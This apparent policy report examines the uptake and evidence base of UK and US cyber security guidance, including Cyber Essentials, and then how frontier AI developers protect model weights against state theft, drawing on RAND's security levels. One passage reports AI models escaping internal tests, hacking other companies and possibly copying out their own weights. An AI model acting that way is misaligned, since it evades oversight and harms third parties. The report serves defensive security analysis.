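Few companies get security advice directly from the government. When Ipsos asked companies where they had looked for advice, 27% named outside IT or security consultants, 4% named any public body and 1% named the NCSC.

Interviewers also read out the names of government campaigns and schemes, and 58% of businesses recognised at least one. Of those, 38% said they had changed something after seeing the guidance and 46% said they had done nothing. About 22% of all businesses therefore reported making a change.

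Even 22 is probably too high, since some companies would have made the change anyway. Some respondents also seem to have claimed to know schemes they had never heard of. The government launched its Software Security Code of Practice in May 2025, three months before the interviews began, yet 22% of businesses said they knew it. Only 17% said they knew Cyber Essentials, which was 11 years old. Ipsos could measure how often this happens by adding an invented scheme to the list. The share of businesses that recognised at least one scheme had risen from 38% a year earlier, but the list had two new names on it, so respondents had more chances to say yes.

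A company may know the advice and still not follow it. An employee of a medium-sized wholesaler or retailer told Ipsos that the company had adopted a new customer database even though the employee had pointed out that it did not support a second proof of identity at login.

Guidance for boards has a similar problem. The government launched the Cyber Governance Code of Practice for directors in April 2025, and around half of large businesses and a third of medium ones had heard of it. Meanwhile, the share of medium businesses that brief senior managers on cyber security at least once a year fell from 78% to 70%.

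In its technical report, DSIT gives a margin of error of up to 2.6 percentage points for the whole business sample, and up to 3.8 for questions that Ipsos asked only half the businesses. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) called the figures clear and insightful, but found the explanation of their uncertainty too complicated and asked DSIT to state the margins plainly.

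Self-reporting is a bigger weakness than sampling. Nobody checks the answers, and companies may want to look good. Some respondents also do not know the facts, such as the 22% who could not say whether their business had cyber insurance.

### Keeping the changes up

Protections that run by themselves are common. Malware protection comes with most office computers, and 81% of businesses have an up-to-date version. Only 34% have a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, which someone has to do every month. Prompt updating is one of the five areas Cyber Essentials covers, and 24% of businesses report controls in all five, down from 29% in 2020/21.

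Small businesses appeared to improve in 2024/25 and then fall back the next year. The share that had assessed their cyber risks dropped from 48% to 41%, and the share with a continuity plan covering cyber security dropped from 53% to 44%. Companies may have lost interest after a year, or the 2024/25 sample may have included unusually careful ones. Ipsos interviews a new sample each time, so the figures don't show which explanation is right. It could find out by interviewing the same few hundred companies every year.

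### The evidence on Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials gives companies a short list of security measures (firewalls, secure settings, control of accounts, malware protection and prompt updates) and a certificate that lasts a year. In the 12 months to February 2024, 31,294 organisations were certified, which The Record calculated was fewer than 1% of the more than 5 million eligible. A great many of those eligible are people who work alone. The certified organisations would be about 2% of the roughly 1.4 million businesses that the Breaches Survey represents.

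In the latest survey, 5% of businesses said they held the certificate, up from 3% a year before. Among large businesses the share rose from 21% to 35%, but the sample included only 155 of them, so the 35% figure could easily be off by seven or eight points. Some respondents may also have confused the certificate with another standard. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), carried out for the government, found that several organisations listed a general quality-management standard when asked about their cyber security standards.

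Pye Tait compared 606 organisations that held or had once held the certificate with 516 that never had. In the first group, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But the evaluation measured opinions and did not count attacks.

The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to the certificate. Around 34% of the certified group worked in information and communication, against 6% of the others. IT or security specialists made up 41% of respondents in the certified group and 8% in the other group, while administrative staff made up 4% and 55%. Certified organisations rated their worry about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10 and the others at 3.7, which Pye Tait reads as a sign of greater awareness among the certified. A security specialist would probably worry more than an office administrator at the same company, so the gap may reflect who answered the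 survey more than how aware the organisations were.

Pye Tait acknowledges that it could not match similar organisations in the two groups. It also relied on certification firms to send their customers the survey link, so satisfied customers may have been more likely to get it and reply.

Certified organisations rated how far they would have adopted the same protections without the scheme. Their average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10, depending on the protection, and the most common answer was 10. Pye Tait suggests that they were already more security-minded, or that they overestimated what they would have done. Either way, the answers are little evidence that the certificate made careless companies careful. The certificate may still have helped a little. One large company found through certification that 500 to 600 of its machines were at the end of their supported life.

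Organisations that drop out tend to do so early. Of the 74 former holders in the evaluation, 53% had held the certificate for only one year.

The technical case for the five protections is stronger. A 2015 study cited by Pye Tait examined 200 flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet and found that the protections dealt with 99% of them. A later study of 20 small and medium-sized companies found 137 such flaws, of which the protections fully dealt with 69% and partly dealt with another 29%. These results concern what the protections can do once a company has them.

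The figure ministers cite most often is NCSC's report that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. NCSC credits the data to the company that provides the free insurance that comes with the certificate. In a 2026 campaign aimed at small firms, the UK government said the figure was "proving it works".

A 92% lower claim rate among certified companies does not prove that certification reduces claims, because selection bias alone could produce the same figure. Suppose certification has no effect, and each year 1 in every 1,000 careful companies makes a claim, compared with 24 in every 1,000 careless ones. If all the certified companies are careful but only half the uncertified ones are, certified companies make 1 claim per 1,000 and uncertified companies make 12.5, so the certified companies make 92% fewer.

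Real companies are not so neatly divided, and the protections very likely prevent some claims. But the published figure can't separate the effect of the protections from the effect of which companies choose to certify. It is also published without the number of claims, so outsiders can't tell whether it is based on hundreds of incidents or a handful. The insurer could produce better evidence by following companies from the year before certification to the year after, and looking separately at those that certified only because a customer told them to.

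### Experiments with security warnings

Researchers have run randomised experiments on warnings about specific flaws. In a 2012 study of 161 websites that hackers had infected with malicious software, Marie Vasek and Tyler Moore randomly assigned owners to receive a detailed warning, a brief one or none. Within 16 days, 62% of the sites with a detailed warning were clean, compared with 45% of those with none. The brief warning did no better than no warning. If the three groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the 17-point gap is around 18 points, so this study alone would not prove much.

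A much larger experiment followed the discovery in April 2014 of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read a server's memory. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues emailed the operators of about 150,000 vulnerable machines, warning a randomly chosen half of the contacts first. The emails cost very little, and by the time the second group received them, 39.5% of the first group had fixed the flaw, compared with 26.8% of the second.

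In 2016, Frank Li and colleagues tested different kinds of warning about security problems, including industrial control systems exposed to the internet. Detailed messages sent directly to the people responsible for the machines worked best, leading an extra 11% of contacts to act compared with a group that got no message. Most contacts still did nothing, those that acted often fixed only part of the problem, and reminders did not help.

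General guidance probably has a smaller effect than these emails. Each email identified a specific vulnerability on a specific machine, and the researchers could check afterwards whether it had been fixed. A booklet on good passwords gives the reader no such reason to act immediately. The results are also a reason to send targeted alerts, like those from NCSC's Early Warning service, rather than publish more guidance.

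The government could test its own letters in a similar way. In October 2025 ministers wrote to the heads of leading British companies, including all of the FTSE 350, asking them to make cyber risk a matter for the board, register for Early Warning and require Cyber Essentials from suppliers. NCSC knows which companies register for Early Warning, so if those just outside the index got no letter, it could compare their registrations with those of the smallest companies inside it.

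### When the same advice gains force

In 2019, Orçun Çetin and colleagues tested advice with and without enforcement on about 220 customers of a Dutch internet provider, mostly households, whose cameras, video recorders and other devices were infected with the Mirai malware. Some customers got an email explaining how to clean the device, and the provider cut others off from the normal internet until they had dealt with the infection. Of the customers it cut off, 92% had removed the infection within 14 days. The emails had no measurable effect compared with sending nothing. Companies might respond differently from households, but the difference between the two approaches was large.

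The non-experimental evidence is rougher. The table compares four ways the advice has gained force in Britain. The first and third rows use Pye Tait's survey, the second uses DSIT's, and the fourth uses the 2018 and 2019 editions of the Breaches Survey.

| Source of force | What followed | Why the figure is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Government contracts and customers that require Cyber Essentials | 52% of holders gave this as their main reason for first certifying | The sample was not random, and some would have certified anyway |
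| Large companies that require it of suppliers, up from 10% to 26% in a year | Small businesses holding it rose from 5% to 12% | Cyberattacks on well-known companies were in the news at the same time |
| Insurers that ask for it | No more than about 3% of holders gave this as their main reason | Insurers may also push companies that certify for other reasons |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), in force from May 2018 | 30% of businesses changed their cyber security policies or processes because of it, and the share with written policies rose from 27% to 33% | Companies reported their own changes |

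If none of the 52% of holders who certified mainly because of the requirement would have done so without it, the requirement roughly doubled the number of certificates. By comparison, 16% of holders certified mainly to improve their security.

More certificates do not necessarily mean more security. Some organisations told Pye Tait that Cyber Essentials was a "tick-box" exercise for winning contracts. The standard certificate relies on the company's own answers, and a company under commercial pressure has more reason to give answers that will pass. Cyber Essentials Plus is harder to fake because it includes outside testing. NCSC says that the wealth manager St James's Place saw around 80% fewer incidents after it required its partner firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus. This is encouraging, but NCSC gives no figure for similar firms without the requirement.

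The UK government has said that organisations which require a Cyber Essentials certificate from third parties "experience fewer third party cyber incidents". In the evaluation it published the same day, 8% of certified organisations had noticed fewer incidents since they began using Cyber Essentials to manage supplier risks, and 57% thought it was too difficult to tell.

### Whom the guidance reaches in the end

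Guidance may mainly reach companies that were already willing to act. The Breaches Survey and the evaluation both support this for companies that find the advice themselves. Secure Innovation and the American site surveys have the same problem.

The other interpretation is that guidance can matter even if few companies read it, because customers, insurers and regulators use it to decide what a responsible company should do. The contract figures support this, as does the case of Tuckers, a firm of criminal defence solicitors that lost clients' files to ransomware in 2020. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, fined the firm £98,000 in 2022. Tuckers had not required a second proof of identity for remote access and had taken about five months to install an important update. NCSC's advice covered both. The ICO also noted that the firm had failed a Cyber Essentials assessment ten months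 before the attack.

Tuckers had sought the assessment voluntarily, and the result later counted against the company, as some American owners feared a site survey might. The case gives companies a reason to fix what an assessor finds, but it may also discourage some from requesting an assessment.

The second interpretation explains more of the growth in certificates, since about three times as many holders got certified to satisfy a contract or customer as to improve their security. It does not show that the guidance made those holders safer, and it leaves out companies that have no demanding customers, no insurer and little contact with regulators.

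The Software Security Code of Practice, a voluntary set of principles for companies that develop or sell software, will test both readings. The UK government launched a group of "ambassadors" to promote the code in January 2026 and added a second group on 29 October, according to its *Software Security Ambassadors Scheme* (2026). The same page justifies the code with an unsourced claim that 59% of organisations suffered a software supply chain attack in the past year. In the Breaches Survey, only 43% of businesses reported any breach or attack.

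By February 2026, DSIT listed 13 ambassadors besides itself and NCSC, including Cisco, Accenture, Lloyds Banking Group and Santander. Within a year, ambassadors that sell software are to put a senior person in charge of following the code, train their staff, and publish a self-assessment or an outside check. Those that buy software are to write the code into their purchasing rules. All the ambassadors helped to develop the policy, so they are the companies most likely to follow it anyway.

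Promises from the buyers matter more. Lloyds and Santander also joined other banks and the NCSC in a 2024 statement that promoted Cyber Essentials among suppliers. If the banks start turning away software companies that ignore the code, the code will affect firms that would never have read it. When the first ambassadors' year ends in January 2027, anyone will be able to count the published self-assessments, but only the banks will know how many suppliers they have refused.

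## What AI developers must protect and which services cover it

The basic measures in government guidance suit almost any company with computers, and frontier AI developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability) need them too. But these developers also own things that a foreign state may spend years trying to obtain, and the free services protect some of these much better than others.

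### What a developer has to guard

Model weights are the obvious target because they cost so much to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief would also need the model's architecture (its basic design), but might be able to work that out from the weights.

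Training methods take up far less space. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million are a few lines of code and that he was sure people were trying to steal them, according to TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*, a Romanian article based on TechCrunch's reporting. An engineer can remember such a secret and take it to his next job, so software that blocks the copying of large files doesn't protect it.

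Research code includes the programs that make thousands of chips train one model together. The accompanying experiment records also need protection, since a rival who knew which experiments had failed could avoid the cost of repeating them. Staff need protection because a foreign intelligence service may bribe or threaten them to gain access to everything else.

Data centres hold both the weights and the chips. They also depend on cooling and building-management systems that attackers can tamper with, as the law firm WilmerHale points out in its client note *Data Center Security* (2026). In March 2026, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain.

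### Where the weights go

A developer makes many copies of a model's weights, and a thief needs to steal only one. During training, the developer regularly saves a complete copy, called a checkpoint, so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. Researchers load copies to test and adjust the model, and other employees use it for their own work. To serve customers, the developer installs copies in data centres in several countries. Customers generally send questions over the internet and never receive the weights, but some large customers run a model on their own machines, so their security matters as much as the developer's.

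A company that keeps 20 checkpoints of each of five models and serves all five from 30 sites has 250 copies of model weights, not counting any that researchers make. It can encrypt the weights in storage and in transit between sites, but ordinary chips have to decrypt them to calculate with them. While the weights are decrypted, someone who controls the machine can read them.

Large weights take longer to steal, which helps the defender. A two-terabyte model would cross a fast ten-gigabit connection in about 27 minutes, but if the hardware let only one gigabyte a day leave the building, copying it out would take five and a half years. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, and others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. A busy service has to send out far more than a gigabyte a day. If a data centre sends customers a million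 tokens a second, or about four megabytes, a thief who hid the weights in 1% of that traffic would have them all in 19 months.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and senior staff at frontier AI companies. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker a system can probably stop, and listed the minimum measures for each.

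| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same trick on everyone | A second proof of identity at login, access logs, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, physical security keys, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
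| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it. SL1 to SL4 also require progressively higher stages of CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model, a free guide to building networks that check every user and device instead of trusting those already inside. A developer that follows RAND's list is therefore using government advice.

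RAND also catalogued 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Attackers can run their own code on a company's machines, steal passwords, break the system that checks permissions, or bypass it by finding a forgotten copy of the weights with weaker protection. Some methods are specific to AI, such as distillation. Others involve picking up signals from isolated equipment, entering a building, tampering with a supplier's product, or bribing, blackmailing or planting an employee. RAND found evidence of real-world use for the vast majority of these methods. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

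The experts then scored how feasible each route was for each kind of attacker, assuming the target was a typical technology company with SL1 defences. Eight routes were probably infeasible for criminal syndicates and less capable attackers but feasible for states. A company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered them.

RAND's approach avoids the main flaw of CISA's Protective Measures Index, which lets a high score for guards offset a low score for fencing. RAND warns that investment against hackers does not compensate for weak protection against spies who recruit staff, so a company has to cover every route of attack.

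### How hard the top levels are

RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Some of the work might take years. SL4 is also hard to reach because it relies on confidential computing, in which data stays encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. That technology was not ready for large-scale use with AI models in mid-2024.

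These judgements about the top levels are less certain than the lists for SL1 and SL2, on which the experts largely agreed. Opinions on the highest levels ranged from the view that SL3 measures would stop everyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some experts said the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

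Later estimates of developers' progress differ. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025) claimed that no company met SL3. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. He stressed that nobody says this publicly. Without an outside audit, both claims are at best informed guesses.

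Researchers have also started to add detail to the top security levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cites US government standards for rooms that hold the most sensitive secrets and for enclosures that block radio signals. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still treated hardware that would protect the weights as a subject for research, and called security against the strongest adversaries one of the hardest problems in the field.

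### Thefts and leaks so far

The best-documented theft from an AI company involved technical files rather than model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors described more than 500 files at trial, while NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the 2025 indictment alleged more than 1,000.

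While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China to build similar systems. One of its documents said "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China, an intern used his identification card so that Ding appeared to be at the office.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported on 20 August that federal judge Vince Chhabria had thrown out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day for the trade-secret thefts, well above the standard range of zero to six months.

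Ding is appealing his trade-secret convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The convictions stand for now, but no court has found that a state directed the theft.

Outsiders have got in too. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal discussion forum in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. OpenAI did not tell the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, but the FBI was better placed to judge that.

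Model weights have also leaked. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's model leaked in 2023 after the company gave it to approved researchers. The French developer Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024 and traced it to a customer's employee. In both cases, the leak came from someone outside the developer who already had a copy.

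The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The developer's own models are a newer danger. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal tests and hacked other companies. A model that can do that might one day copy its own weights out of the developer's systems, a route missing from RAND's 2024 catalogue.

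### Which attackers developers aim to stop

Anthropic's safety policy included the ASL-3 Security Standard, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes. The standard was meant to make the company "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its model weights. It covered criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees, roughly the group that RAND's SL3 should stop. It also covered state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not states that design an attack specifically for Anthropic.

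Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against state-level theft, especially if AI progress sped up dramatically. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, when the company registered to sell shares that October, it named states among the threats to its data, along with insiders, job applicants using false identities, and employees pressured by outsiders to share information. Companies use a prospectus to warn investors about what might go wrong, so the list shows which attackers worry Anthropic, but it doesn't show which ones the company can stop.

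The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some other developers have committed to protecting weights from cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. It adds that current security may not be enough to stop sophisticated attackers.

### Which services cover what

The table matches what a developer has to protect with the five kinds of help described earlier: CISA's site survey, CISA's network tests, NPSA's personnel advice, threat briefings from the FBI, the NSA or their British counterparts, and the Secure Innovation guidance for start-ups. A dash means the service does little or nothing.

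| What to protect | Site survey | Network test | Personnel advice | Threat briefing | Start-up guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Doors and guards around them | Whether an intruder can reach them | Who should have access | Who is trying to steal them | Limit access to those who need it |
| Training methods | – | Whether an intruder can open the documents | Screening of staff | Which methods spies are after | What to tell investors and partners |
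| Research code | – | Whether an intruder can open it | Screening of staff | Current attacks on code | Limit access |
| Staff | Whether background checks exist | Whether they fall for deceptive emails | Main subject | How foreign services approach them | Screening and travel |
| Developer's own data centres | Building, power, water | Office and control networks, if the developer agrees | Guards and contractors | Planned sabotage | – |
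| Data centres owned by others | Only if the owner asks | Only if the owner agrees | – | The owner may get it | Check suppliers |
| Chips that process the weights | – | – | – | Known flaws | – |

The row for chips has the least coverage. Protecting weights while a chip is using them depends on how the manufacturer designed the chip, and an adviser cannot add that protection later. The NSA and its partners have recommended keeping weights in a hardware security module, but companies build these devices for cryptographic keys, which are much smaller than model weights. RAND recommended developing a similar device for AI models.

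Insider access is another gap, although almost every column of the table has an entry for it. CISA's testers can find a folder that too many people can open, and NPSA can advise on screening those people. But none of the services redesigns the software through which hundreds of researchers use the weights, or monitors how they use their access. Google had given Ding access to confidential information as part of his job. Testing whether intruders could break in would probably not have caught him, but comparing his badge records with his travel might have.

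The services are also hard to use for data centres that belong to other companies. Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Only the owner can ask CISA for a site survey, so a developer that rents the machines cannot request one. It has to negotiate security promises into its contract instead, sometimes with a cloud company that sells rival models.

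### Whether developers count as critical infrastructure

The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and AI is not one of them. Johnson reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit group, wants the government to add AI and put CISA in charge of the sector's cyber security. The group's definition would cover model weights, data centres and chips. According to Johnson, the designation brings federal help that is often free, including incident response, security software and tailored threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects frontier models to be designated one day, perhaps through an existing sector such as information technology.

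The lobbying continued in late November 2026. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, cites sources who say that the designation would mainly help companies and police exchange information about AI's critics. Congress or the White House could address this objection by limiting the sharing of data about citizens while still offering developers network tests. In early December, a government statement listed AI developers and cloud providers separately from "our critical infrastructure providers", according to The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026). The wording suggests that AI developers still lacked the designation, but it has no legal force.

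Developers can still get some services without the designation. CISA offers walk-throughs even to churches and fairgrounds, and a developer could argue that it already belongs to the information technology sector. The designation matters more for scarce services, such as the two-week network tests that CISA gives to high-priority operators, and it will matter even more if CISA concentrates on the infrastructure whose failure would do the most damage.

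The UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024 and promised them priority access to the security agencies. It has not done the same for AI developers, though NPSA may still decide to help them as a "high risk, sensitive" sector. A British developer with 2,000 employees is too big for a subsidised security review and has no infrastructure status of its own.

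### A start-up and a company of 4,000

The 20-person start-up that trains models to read medical scans keeps its weights in one folder with a cloud provider, which already guards the buildings. Its most likely attackers are opportunistic criminals, a competitor or a dubious investor. The subsidised review would recommend tighter control of accounts and the folder. RAND includes both measures in SL1 and SL2, so acting on the review moves the company up RAND's security levels. The review itself costs the company only £500.

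AI tools can now do some of the work that the review leaves out. In Newcomer's *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, Erik Bernhardsson of the infrastructure company Modal says his firm uses AI models to replace some of its expensive outside security consultants. Jean-Denis Greze of Town, an AI assistant start-up, says continuous security monitoring has become worth its price. The same tools also help attackers, who Bernhardsson thinks can now exploit a weak system within hours. Neither the review nor the tools would be likely to stop a state that seriously wanted the start-up's model.

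A developer might have 4,000 employees, 300 of whom can access the weights, and keep its computers in three cloud companies' buildings. It would be too large for the subsidised review. CISA could survey its offices, but the developer probably already has guards, cameras and a security manager. Anthropic, for example, has its own security team and in 2024 announced sweeps of its offices for hidden devices, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. RAND places such sweeps at SL3.

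This developer's hardest problem is the 300 people. Suppose that each has a 1 in 2,000 chance in any year of copying the weights or letting somebody else do so through their account. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 14%

With 20 people it would be 1%. The rate is a guess, but the calculation shows why some of RAND's experts wanted so few people to have access. An adviser can recommend cutting access to 20 people, but the developer then has to build software that lets the other 280 do their research without direct access to the weights. None of the free services will help write it.

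Even large companies make basic mistakes that a simple test would catch. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian state hackers had got into its corporate email by guessing the password of an old test account that did not require a second proof of identity. But a company of that size can pay for its own tests, and RAND expects outside testing from SL2 upwards.

Threat briefings would be the most useful of the five services to an AI developer, because it cannot buy what an intelligence agency knows. The FBI might warn, for instance, that a foreign intelligence service was sending applicants with false identities, though the developer would still have to find those applicants itself. Governments vet people who need access to state secrets, but none of the five services extends that vetting to engineers who work only with a company's own secrets.

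## Whether government advisers can test defences against state theft of model weights

A developer can follow every recommendation from a site survey and a threat briefing and still not know whether a foreign state could steal its weights. To find out, it needs someone to judge how a very capable attacker would fare against the finished system. The developer needs good grounds for believing that a well-funded state would probably fail, even with patience, help from insiders and software flaws unknown to the manufacturer, but it does not need proof that theft is impossible.

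The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes a top state attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with techniques years ahead of those publicly known, working for years with up to $1 billion. In *AI Integrity*, a report on secret tampering with AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) put a more routine operation by a leading state at about 100 people, a year and $10 million. CISA's standard network test takes about two weeks. Six testers would put in 12 working weeks in that time, compared with roughly 4,600 for 100 people over a year. No test can match that effort, so a good one has to give the testers shortcuts.

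### What a competent assessor needs

Assessors need to know how states break into systems, and most of that is secret. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about what states can do, and an assessor who relies on published cases will probably underestimate a state's abilities. For systems meant to withstand state hackers, RAND therefore asks for testers who have dealt with intelligence agencies.

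Assessors also have to understand AI computing clusters, the thousands of linked chips on which developers train and run models. They need to know where copies of the weights are stored, which programs load them, and which shortcuts researchers take when a training run fails. Banerjee and Aarne point out that people who are good at breaking into networks usually lack machine-learning expertise, while machine-learning specialists may not know the methods a state would use.

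To test these defences, government advisers need extensive access from the developer. *AI Security Priorities* proposes that testers who imitate the most capable states get employees' login details, entry to buildings, full knowledge of the system, and a foothold in the network. The foothold stands in for a flaw the developer doesn't know about, so the testers can start where a state would be after using such a flaw, without needing one of their own.

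Testing defences against state theft of model weights takes a lot of time, which *AI Security Priorities* proposes specifying in person-years of elite expertise. The developer then has to fix the weaknesses the testers find, for example within two weeks for urgent ones and four weeks for serious ones, and the testers have to return to check whether the fixes work.

Assessors must also be free to report bad news. Companies often give testers too little money or put important systems off limits. The draft SL5 standard leaves a gap here by making the company's own chief security officer, or a site security manager, responsible for approving its secure facilities. Government advisers don't depend on the company for their pay, but they may end up assessing measures they recommended, such as the layout of a server room, and they would be poor judges of those. *AI Security Priorities* suggests keeping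 auditing separate from advice.

### Who could do the test

The table gives a judgement of each possible assessor.

| Assessor | Knowledge of state attacks | Understanding of AI clusters | Access and time | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's advisers and testers | Good on known methods | Little published evidence | By invitation; two weeks for the standard test, months for a red team | Good |
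| NCSC and NPSA staff | Very good, through GCHQ and MI5 | Guidance, but no published tests of clusters | By invitation | Good |
| NSA | Probably the best | Growing, through its AI Security Center | By invitation | Good, but the agency has its own interest in the models |
| US defence-industry inspectors | Good on spies and insiders, limited on hacking | Little published evidence | Right of entry, but only for classified work | Good |
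| Private testing firms | Good, except for the most capable states | Often the best | Whatever the client buys | Weaker, because the client pays |

CISA designed its standard test around known threats. The test is worth doing at an AI developer, which may have forgotten accounts like any other organisation, but passing it shows little about whether the developer could withstand a state. CISA's red teams come closer to testing that. However, *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that the agency's job cuts included some red team members, without giving a number. CISA is hiring again, but Richard Forno, a cyber security academic at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, told Bhakta that the government's treatment of its employees had made it an unattractive place for specialists to work.

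Pay makes recruitment harder still. Ordinary US federal salaries are capped just below $200,000 a year. DHS has a separate pay system for cyber specialists with a higher cap, but leading AI developers advertise security engineering jobs at more than $300,000 plus shares.

In Britain, NCSC and NPSA can both draw on secret intelligence. But NCSC leaves most penetration testing of companies to private firms, and NPSA's work is mainly advice. Neither publishes how many of its staff could attack a data centre or what it pays them. They look better suited to reviewing a developer's plans and its handling of insiders than to carrying out a long trial attack.

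The NSA knows how states break into computer networks because it does so itself. In a classified exercise in 1997, an NSA team simulated attacks on American military networks and infrastructure using only publicly available tools and ordinary equipment, and the defences proved inadequate. The agency does not disclose the size of its workforce, so outsiders can't tell how many testers it could spare. The military was short of testers in the mid-2010s, when the Pentagon's testing office reported that demand for military red teams had more than doubled in three years while private companies and new military cyber units were hiring their members away.

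The NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing AI models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The programme tests the models' capabilities rather than their developers' security. It should give NSA staff useful experience with AI, but developers may hesitate to show the NSA how their weights could be reached, because the agency also wants access to their models.

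The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency inspects about 12,500 American sites where contractors handle classified information, and it runs most of the federal government's background checks. Its inspectors know how to spot foreign ownership, weak vetting and careless storage. These skills matter because RAND's top security level requires protection equal to that of the most closely held US secrets. But the inspectors check whether a site follows the rules, and secrets can still be stolen from a site that does. Edward Snowden had a security clearance when he copied the NSA's documents. The inspectors' authority also covers only classified information, so even a developer with defence contracts could refuse to let them examine its own weights.

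Private firms can pay more than governments and often know AI systems best. *AI Security Priorities* says developers can buy tests that imitate criminals and some of the leading state hackers, but no commercial service can fully simulate the most capable states. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, and they disclose that Irregular may profit if people follow their recommendations. Their admission that commercial tests are limited is more credible because it does not help sell Irregular's existing tests.

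None of these assessors meets all the requirements, and the visiting advisers described earlier fall furthest short. A mixed team would do better. Banerjee and Aarne propose that intelligence agencies attack the developers' infrastructure while private firms try to corrupt the models. A pilot would involve one or two volunteer developers, with two or three more in the second year. From the third year, the government could make the tests compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. Banerjee and Aarne are mainly concerned with tampering, but the agencies' attacks would also test defences against weight theft, because thieves and saboteurs both have to get into the developer's systems.

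There is a precedent in British banking. Since 2014 the Bank of England has run a scheme in which private testers attack banks' live systems, guided by government and commercial intelligence about potential attackers.

### Secret methods and inside knowledge

An agency that attacks foreign networks knows which defences have stopped it and which looked strong but failed. It may also know what a particular rival state has tried elsewhere. *AI Security Priorities* concludes that government tests based on such intelligence can be better than commercial ones. This is expert judgement, and nobody has published a comparison of the two kinds of test at AI developers.

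But the agency's best methods work only while they are secret. If it used one against a developer, the developer's logs would record traces of it, and engineers might identify the flaw it exploited and report it to the manufacturer. The agency would then lose a tool it may be using against a foreign government. It is likely to hold such methods back, as its testers did in 1997. Withstanding a test with public tools does not show whether a developer could withstand the secret ones.

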